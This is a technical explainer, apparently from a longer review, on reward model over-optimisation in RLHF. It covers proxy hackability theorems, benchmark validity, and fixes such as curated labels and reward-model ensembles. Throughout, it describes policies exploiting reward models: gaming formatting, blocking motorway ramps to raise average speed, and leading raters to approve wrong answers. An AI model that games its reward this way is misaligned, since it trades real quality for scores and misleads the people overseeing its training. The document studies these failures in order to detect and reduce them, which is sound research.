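Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the generated texts, but the distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous. The generated texts are the more relevant test because a policy starts from ordinary language.

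Random samples rarely contain extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. They found none worth exploiting. A policy that used the best sequence in 1% of its answers would move 13.35 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward.

This is decent but not conclusive evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and the researchers measured the scores, not the errors. Light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove it. Both reward models are also small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the finding may not carry over to newer ones or to rewards from other sources, such as profits. A model with a length limit has finitely many possible answers, so its errors can't be infinite. In practice, the risk depends on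 whether the errors behave like a heavy tail over the range that a policy can reach.

Light tails would not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that error and quality are not independent, but they also say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### When is a proxy impossible to hack?

A developer might hope for a proxy that is imperfect but safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when one exists. Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's average true reward and $\tilde{J}(\pi)$ for its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies for which

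$$\tilde{J}(\pi_1) < \tilde{J}(\pi_2) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi_1) > J(\pi_2)$$

In other words, switching from one to the other would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. This condition is very easy to meet, even for a proxy that ranks every answer correctly:

| | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 1 | 2 |
| Answer C | 3 | 3 |
| Policy that gives A or C with equal probability | 1.5 | 1.5 |
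| Policy that always gives B | 1 | 2 |

This reward model would have a pairwise accuracy of 100%. But it overrates B relative to the other two, so moving from the mixed policy to B raises the score but lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy reward can nearly always be hacked, meaning that a change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If policies can choose answers at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The same result holds when only policies with a nearly optimal proxy reward are considered.

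If there are finitely many policies to choose from, however, some imperfect proxies are safe. In one of the paper's examples, a robot either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms, one of which is the attic. A proxy that rewards it for only two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

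Language models sample their words at random, so they are closer to the case where the impossibility result holds. They don't fit it exactly, because the theorem requires a set of policies in which every probability can vary a little, independently of the rest, and even a trillion-parameter model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts. But the example above requires only three answers and a policy that can mix two of them, which a language model can do.

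A bigger limitation is that the definition counts any pair of policies, even if training would never move from one to the other. In the table, a policy trained to the end would settle on C, which is best by both measures. Best-of-n sampling would also be safe, since it uses only the order of the scores. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. They still recommend checking a policy before deployment instead of trusting a learned reward.

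### Proxies that are good only near the starting policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a more forgiving definition. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and optimising it counts as hacking only if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the starting policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when cars behave normally. A policy trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway's entrance ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved faster while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

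This definition permits a useful guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation under the starting policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations of the starting policy's rewards. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Chi-squared ($\chi^2$) also measures how far the policy has moved. It averages the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's answers and subtracts 1, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. An answer that has become 1,000 times as likely counts as 999 in $\chi^2$ and 6.9 in KL divergence. A penalty on $\chi^2$ is therefore much harsher on answers the starting policy almost never gave.

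For best-of-n sampling, $\chi^2$ is $n^2/(2n-1) - 1$ if answers never repeat. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.71, about the value in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the guarantee runs out quickly:

| n | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if the relationship stays linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 1.77 | None | 1.25 |

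Best-of-n sampling often keeps improving answers well beyond 16 samples, so the guarantee is too conservative for a developer to use in deciding when to stop. It is more useful for showing the importance of a strong correlation and a short distance.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. They trained each version five times and report the median:

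| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty | 16.94 |

Training without a penalty lost 7.2 points, so some penalty was clearly essential. $\chi^2$ scored only 0.13 points higher than KL, and the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so this experiment doesn't establish that $\chi^2$ is better. The table shows each penalty at its best strength, which a developer without access to the true reward would struggle to find.

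### Which of these causes have researchers seen in language models?

The decline is well documented with both human raters and gold reward models, so independent normal noise can't be the whole explanation. Such noise probably accounts for part of the gap between proxy and gold reward, since even good proxies correlate imperfectly with the gold reward.

The most direct evidence concerns spurious features. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, formatting inflated one policy's scores. This fits the causal kind of Goodhart's law, because the policy had changed a feature that raised the score more than it improved quality. But formatting mattered little with their other proxy reward model, so the cause can vary between reward models.

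Distribution shift is the usual explanation for the decline, but the evidence for it is less direct. Gao and colleagues expect the extremal kind to be mainly responsible, and they interpret the smaller $\beta$ coefficients of larger reward models as a sign that those models handle unfamiliar answers better. They did not test this separately. A test would need to measure whether the reward model makes larger errors on the optimised policy's new answers or whether errors it already made have become more common, because both would produce the same falling curve.

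Catastrophic Goodhart remains theoretical for reward models trained on people's choices, given the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found. Gao and colleagues' experiments offer no evidence about adversarial Goodhart either, because their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model.

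## Do benchmark scores show which reward model to train with?

Training a policy takes far longer than scoring a fixed set of answers, so developers usually compare reward models on a benchmark first. RewardBench 2, a popular benchmark, takes about 8 minutes to run on an 8-billion-parameter reward model. This shortcut works only if reward models with higher scores also produce better policies.

### How RewardBench 2 works

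The first benchmark for reward models, *RewardBench* (2024), had them choose between two answers to each prompt. Its successor by Malik and colleagues has 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer among four, so guessing on those is right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, which makes them less likely to be in the reward models' training data.

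| Domain | Prompts | What a right answer does | How the researchers identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | A program checked the rule |
| Mathematics | 183 | Solves the problem | Majority vote of models' answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Declines what it should not help with | Written criteria, then a manual check |
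| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | Wrong answers respond to an altered question |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any of several equally valid answers | Manual check |

The last domain tests whether a reward model gives equally correct answers very different scores. For example, a request to name a colour of the rainbow has seven right answers. Every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the spread among the right answers. If "red" scores 2.0, "green" 1.5 and "brown" 0.5, the gap is 1.0 and the spread is 0.5, so the model passes both checks. If "red" scored 4.0, the spread would be 2.5 and the model would fail the second check. A policy would then gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than from "brown" to "green".

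The overall score is the plain average of the six domains. These are some of the highest scores that Malik and colleagues published in 2025:

| Model | Overall | Precise instructions | Factuality | Mathematics | Focus | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b (LLM judge) | 82.1 | 54.4 | 87.2 | 72.7 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 90.1 |
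| Gemini 2.5 Pro (LLM judge) | 79.5 | 61.9 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (LLM judge) | 76.5 | 41.9 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 83.7 |

The Skywork model had the best overall score, but it got only 66.3% of the precise instruction prompts right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it by 12 points in mathematics. The domain scores are also rough. There were only 160 prompts on precise instructions, so the margin of error on Skywork's score there is about 7 points either way.

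Leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, partly because picking the best of four answers is harder than picking the better of two. The two scores are also less closely correlated for other developers' models than for those Malik and colleagues trained, possibly because other developers tuned their models to the original benchmark.

### Good predictions for best-of-n, poor ones for reinforcement learning

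Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-n sampling. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills, and each reward model picked one. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. The researchers chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones gave too many correct answers for the reward model's pick to matter much.

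They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. It averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Seven of the 17 results show the pattern:

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
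| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best at picking answers but raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. A deliberately bad one that scored below chance raised it by almost as much. Nine reward models shared the policy's lineage (the models it descended from) and training prompts. They scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved on similar data. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show any later decline.

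The published scores for all 17 reward models give these correlations with RewardBench 2:

| Use | All 17 reward models | Without the three trained on flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| PPO | 0.72 | −0.72 |

The benchmark easily identifies a broken reward model, but among the working ones, higher scores went with worse results after PPO. The overall correlation between scores and results therefore depends heavily on how many broken models the researchers include.

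Malik and colleagues attribute the poor PPO results to mismatches in lineage and training prompts. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT share a base model and differ only in their later training, so even closely related models can be a bad match. The researchers recommend applying a top reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of using the finished reward model.

That advice is sensible, but the evidence that lineage matters comes from one policy and three mismatched reward models. In Wang and colleagues' over-optimisation experiments, using a proxy and a policy from the same family made little difference. A mismatch is a reason to test a reward model more carefully, but it doesn't prove that the model will fail.

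### Which answers should the test contain?

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* studied the link between accuracy and policy quality in a more controlled setting. The researchers trained ten reward models from the same Llama model with 8 billion parameters, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs.

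For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered. Write $J$ for the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ for the starting policy, $\pi$ for the policy optimised with the proxy and $\pi^*$ for the one optimised with the gold reward:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

If the gold reward starts at 1.0 and reaches 3.0 with the gold model but only 2.0 with the proxy, the share is 50%.

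The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. The paper calls the link weak, which seems to understate these correlations, but proxies with similar accuracy still led to quite different policies. The setting also favoured the benchmark, because the reward models differed only in random label noise and the researchers optimised the policies on the benchmark's own prompts.

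They next changed the test answers. Sampling them from the policy itself, whose answers the reward model will score, raised the correlation for PPO slightly, to 0.65, but lowered it for best-of-n sampling to 0.64.

The quality of the test answers mattered more. The most useful tests compared middling answers with poor ones for best-of-n sampling, and the best answers with middling ones for PPO. The researchers attribute this to PPO moving the policy further, so that the reward model spends more of the training comparing good answers with one another. A test with obviously wrong answers is a poor measure of how the reward model performs at that stage. The focus domain of RewardBench 2 may have this problem, since several leading models score above 95% on it.

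Accuracy in a domain also predicted PPO results in that domain poorly. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at only 0.15 with the policy's results on mathematics. Accuracy on safety prompts correlated more strongly with results on chat prompts (0.61) than accuracy on chat prompts did (0.35). For best-of-n sampling, accuracy in a domain was usually a better predictor of results in that domain.

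### When people judged the trained policies

These experiments used automatic tests or a gold reward model to judge the policies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge them instead in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, combines 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena with 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check.

"How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF" tested which of its benchmark's measures matter by using nine well-known reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer was paired as "chosen" with a randomly ranked answer as "rejected", and the model was trained on these pairs with DPO. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models and three unmodified ones, without knowing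 which was which.

| Reward model used for training | Lead over the starting policy | Arena score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 38 | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene-RM-8B | 31 | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 26 | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| None (starting policy) | – | 1178 (1168–1187) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −2 | 1176 (1166–1185) |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | −5 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
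| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | −6 | 1172 (1163–1180) |

Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting policy, but the intervals overlap, so training with those reward models probably made little difference. On the usual Elo scale, the best policy's 38-point lead over the starting policy means it would win about 55% of comparisons between the two. A reward model's size was a poor predictor of how well its policy scored. The largest reward model produced the lowest-ranked policy, and the policy trained with the smaller InternLM2 model scored 31 points higher than the one trained with the larger. The Skywork model in the table had the best average in RM-Bench's test of style and correctness, described above.

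Among these nine reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. Pairwise accuracy on the Arena votes best predicted policy quality, with a correlation of up to 0.77. Using accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories instead of its average accuracy raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category during training.

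With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures and reported the best, which tends to exaggerate the result. Both the test and the outcome came from Chatbot Arena users, so the test may predict other people's preferences less well. The experiment used DPO, which works from a fixed set of answers, so it provides little evidence about PPO.

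### Why perfect accuracy is not enough

Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are, but reinforcement learning depends on those gaps. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly.

The cause is low reward variance. For a given prompt, this is the average squared difference between the score of an answer sampled from the policy and the policy's mean score. If the policy's likely answers all get nearly the same score, the scores give little basis for favoring one over another. Razin and colleagues show that the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least in inverse proportion to the cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten.

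An example with three answers and invented scores shows how a less accurate reward model can be faster:

| Answer | How often the policy gives it | True reward | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 45% | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |

Reward model 1 orders all three pairs correctly. Reward model 2 ranks A and B in the wrong order, so its pairwise accuracy is 67%. But its variance is 0.082, compared with 0.00004 for reward model 1.

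Suppose the policy has one adjustable number per answer, and a softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. With probabilities $\pi_i$, scores $r_i$ and true rewards $G_i$, the average true reward initially rises at the rate

$$\sum_i \pi_i^2\,(r_i - \bar r)(G_i - \bar G)$$

where the bars mark the policy's averages. This gives 0.00037 for reward model 1 and 0.0058 for reward model 2. The less accurate reward model improves the policy about 16 times as fast, because it makes C stand out. Its mistake about A and B costs little, since neither answer is much good.

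Best-of-n sampling would reverse the verdict, because a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best answer in the sample.

### Does normalising the scores solve this?

Many training methods rescale the scores. One of them, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their mean score and divides by their standard deviation. In the example, dividing each reward model's scores by its own standard deviation changes the rates to 0.056 and 0.020, which makes reward model 1 almost three times as fast as reward model 2. Normalising within a group can therefore reverse the conclusion when the small gaps are meaningful.

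In practice, small score gaps may reflect little more than wording, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies those gaps too. Groups are also small. If the policy samples eight answers, there is a 43% chance that none is C, and normalising then turns the minor difference between A and B into a full-sized update. If all the answers get exactly the same score, normalising has no difference to magnify.

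Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, and low variance still slowed training. Unlike GRPO's normalisation, using one scale for all prompts keeps small reward gaps on a particular prompt small. In preliminary tests, multiplying the scores by a constant did not change the trends. The researchers also ran some experiments with GRPO and report that the implications of their theory hold for it. But their proof covers unnormalised rewards, so the minimum training time it establishes does not carry over directly to GRPO.

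### What happened in real training runs

Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, with a larger reward model as the gold reward. They made one of the proxies by squeezing the gold model's scores together without changing their order:

| Reward | Variance on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
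|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on the policy's answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in gold reward, while accuracy on the policy's answers correlated at −0.28. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one built to be accurate and slow, so they illustrate the theory better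 than they describe typical reward models.

High variance alone doesn't make a reward model good for training either. In a second experiment with four public reward models and several policies, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in the gold reward, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy, so no single leaderboard can show which one to use for every policy.

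### Some mistakes do no harm

A follow-up, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), shows that accuracy also doesn't distinguish harmless mistakes from harmful ones. Some mistakes even help. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and every other answer has a reward of −1. Training pushes each answer up in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, so the initial push towards the mediocre answer is about 26 times as strong as the push towards the best one. The policy can then keep favouring the mediocre answer for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would prevent this.

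Shang and colleagues therefore propose a harm-aware accuracy. It does not penalize a wrong ranking if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average reward, because training will usually make such answers rarer anyway. For example, if the policy's average reward is 2.0, a reward model incurs no penalty for scoring the better answer 0.5 and the rejected one 1.0.

They trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. The results were similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2. Adjusting how a benchmark counts mistakes therefore helps only a little.

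### What to measure on the policy itself

A benchmark score is useful for ruling out weak reward models and for choosing one for best-of-n sampling. The test prompts should preferably be close to the intended use. For example, Ma and colleagues report that their personalised benchmark predicts the quality of personalised answers better than general benchmarks do. For reinforcement learning, a developer should use the score to make a shortlist and then test those models on the policy.

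Some of this testing takes little effort. A developer can sample several answers to each training prompt, score them with every candidate reward model and measure how far apart the scores are. Raters can then compare some of those answers, especially the better ones, to check whether the gaps reflect quality. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' answers but low accuracy on the policy's own were slow to improve the policy and prone to reward hacking. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's answers, but its reward models differed only in random label noise, which probably affects all kinds of answers similarly.

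Other problems appear only during training. *R-Align* (2026) describes two reward models with similar benchmark results, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that were each used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but in separate tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

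*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of reasoning models, also found that higher RewardBench scores did not always lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. The larger reward model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition.

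The most informative check is therefore a trial run with each shortlisted reward model, evaluating the policy at several points with raters or tests not used in training. A trial that is too short can mislead. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, training on some proxy rewards worked better at first than training on the gold reward, but with longer training the proxies' gains levelled off sooner and could reverse.

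## Which repairs to reward models work, and how far?

If a trial run goes badly, the right repair depends on what caused the failure. Cleaner labels won't help if the policy has moved to answers that nobody has compared, and a second reward model won't help if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Most published repairs address one fault each, and few researchers have asked people to judge the results.

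### Better labels

The largest gains so far have come from fixing the data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and used 26 million of them to train ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One of the 8-billion-parameter models led the RewardBench 2 table above.

People did the most careful work in the first stage. Annotators had to look up facts with a search engine and have code run before judging it. They could consult language models but made the final decision themselves. The team then tested its current reward model on these human-checked comparisons and searched for similar unchecked ones. It added eight for each wrong prediction but only one for each correct prediction made with 90% confidence. Language models labelled the new comparisons, with similar human-checked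 examples in their prompts. Eight rounds of this produced about a million comparisons.

The second stage was automatic. The team trained a reward model on only the human-checked data, then kept each comparison whose original label agreed with that model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage.

More training data did not improve reward models by itself. One team added 12 million uncurated comparisons and saw no improvement over its initial reward model, but an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated comparisons beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Merging the popular public datasets didn't help either. A reward model trained on all of them averaged 68.9 across seven benchmarks, while one trained on the best single dataset averaged 69.4.

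The way people worked also made a difference. In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues varied what annotators could see and use:

| Who checked the added comparisons | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (starting reward model) | 71.0 |
| People who saw only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| People who also saw notes on what a good answer needed | 72.1 |
| People who followed the full protocol, with search and other tools | 74.2 |

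The 0.4-point gain from unaided human judgement could be noise, because reward models trained on the three batches before the experiment differed by up to 0.6 points. In a separate test, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points. Unaided human judgement was therefore hardly more useful than a language model's, and most of the benefit came from giving people guidance and tools.

Human guidance also improved the automatic labelling. After eight rounds, the curated data gave a score of 79.0, and adding rejected comparisons with their labels reversed raised it to 83.0. Without human-checked examples to help the language models find wrong labels, the score was 74.2, and adding the reversed comparisons raised it only to 74.5.

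Curation also greatly reduced a spurious preference for elaborate style. On RM-Bench comparisons where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the new 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model is right 86.5% of the time, compared with 49.3% for the second version of the team's earlier Llama-based model, which is the same size. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the new data is right only 70.1% of the time, so the base model also matters.

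These reward models also trained better policies. The table shows average scores on four chat benchmarks:

| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | With the earlier Llama-based reward model | With the new Llama-based reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.2 | 31.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 45.9 | 52.3 |

The new Llama-based reward model also trained the Qwen policy better than a new Qwen-based one did (52.3 against 50.2), although it was twice as large. This is some evidence that a reward model and policy don't need a shared lineage. But these are final scores, so they don't show whether longer training would have led to over-optimisation.

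The approach is affordable. Liu and colleagues assume that a human check costs 50 cents, a guided label from a language model 5 cents and an automatic check 1 cent. At those prices, $50,000 would buy 50,000 human checks, 250,000 guided labels and 1.25 million automatic checks together.

Curation can't settle genuine disagreements, though. Every comparison still has one winner, and the second stage removes or reverses labels that conflict with the annotators' view. If the original rater wanted a shorter answer than the annotators did, the process treats that preference as a mistake.

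### Training methods that ignore suspect labels

Changing the training method has worked less well than changing the data. Several teams modified the loss function of Skywork's earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model. Liu and colleagues compared these variants with the original on seven benchmarks, and the original had the highest average score.

Methods designed for wrong labels do help when the errors are random. Pan and colleagues use optimal transport, the mathematics of rearranging one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Here the two distributions are the labels in the data and the reward model's predictions. Matching the label of answer $i$ to the prediction for answer $j$ costs

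$$C_{ij} = \|z_i - z_j\|^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

where $z$ is a list of numbers representing an answer's meaning, $r_i$ is the label, $\hat r_j$ is the prediction and $\ell$ measures the difference between them. A match is cheap if the two answers mean similar things and the label fits the prediction.

Ordinary optimal transport has to match every label. Pan and colleagues require matches for only a share $\kappa$ of them, so the labels that are hardest to match drop out of training. Suppose ten answers are nearly identical, and nine are labeled "good" and one "bad". The reward model learns to predict "good" for all ten, so the "bad" label has no close match, and with $\kappa = 0.9$ the method discards it.

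The researchers flipped some of the labels in three datasets and measured the squared error of the resulting scores:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best earlier method | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

Earlier methods had already achieved most of the improvement. When the team used its reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, scores on three safety tests rose from 0.727 to 0.745, 0.217 to 0.268, and 0.658 to 0.684, with another language model as the judge.

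The method assumes that correct labels are more consistent with their neighbours than wrong ones are. This assumption is easier to meet when labels are flipped at random, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that systematic noise could break it. If raters nearly always approve confident errors, the rare label that correctly rejects one is the outlier, and the method would discard it. It could discard a minority's preferences for the same reason.

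A developer also has to choose $\kappa$, which works best near the share of clean labels. Nobody knows that share in real data, and the estimates of label noise described earlier for public datasets range from 1% to 48%.

### Fresh comparisons

Clean labels on old answers provide little information about the answers the policy later learns to write. Christiano and colleagues addressed this problem in 2017 by collecting comparisons on the policy's latest answers.

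The odd phrase that the reward model overrated in the discussion of distribution shift shows why collecting fresh comparisons of the trained policy's answers works. Among 10,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers, only about two include the phrase, too few to correct the score. After training with $\beta = 1$, 69% of answers contain it. In 43% of fresh comparisons, exactly one of the two answers contains the phrase, so 1,000 comparisons give raters about 430 chances to reject it.

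New comparisons between the policy's answers provide little evidence about the phrase if they are collected too late. With $\beta = 0.5$, 99.998% of answers contain the phrase, so almost every new comparison has it in both answers. Developers can avoid this by collecting comparisons before the policy has moved that far, or by pairing its answers with those of an earlier policy.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model in place of human raters. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold reward, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. Starting each round from the base policy was the most robust approach, although it left less flexibility to optimise. This makes sense because a policy that continues from the previous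 round also keeps the faults it learned from the previous reward model.

A gold model labels answers consistently in every round, but people may become easier to fool. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, readers approved more wrong answers after the policy had trained with RLHF. New comparisons from those readers would have taught the next reward model to favour the same errors. Repeated collection can correct a reward model that misjudges unfamiliar answers only if the raters judge those answers correctly.

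### Several reward models instead of one

An answer that exploits a quirk of one reward model may not score highly on another. Developers can therefore score each answer with an ensemble of reward models and average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty when the scores differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste and colleagues, is an early study of this approach.

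An example with invented scores shows what each rule can catch:

| Answer | True value | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploits model 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Exploits both models | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |

Averaging the two models' scores ranks the second answer above the sound one, but taking the lower score does not. Subtracting half the gap between the two scores from their average gives the lower score, so a disagreement penalty can produce the same ranking. The third answer still beats the sound one under every rule, because both models overrate it.

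The benefit of averaging depends on how often the errors coincide. If two errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ each have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2}\right) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

Averaging the scores of two reward models halves the variance of the error if their errors are uncorrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts the variance by only 10%, which reduces the typical size of the error by 5%.

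Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the general case as an effective number of independent models. For $J$ models with average correlation $\rho$, it is

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation of errors | 2 models | 4 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
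| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In their test with real models, an ensemble of four reward models was worth about 1.5 independent models, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.56 between the four models' errors. This figure is uncertain because they measured errors against another learned model. Random errors in that model look like errors shared by all four, and any errors it actually shares with them go undetected.

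More optimisation can easily cancel such a small gain. Afrin and Shihab prove that, if extreme errors are rare enough, the expected overrating of the highest-scoring of $K$ answers is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. For normally distributed errors, $v$ is the variance of the ensemble's average error. Going from one model to an effective 1.5 models lowers this limit by 18%, but increasing $K$ from 16 to 64 raises it back to its original value.

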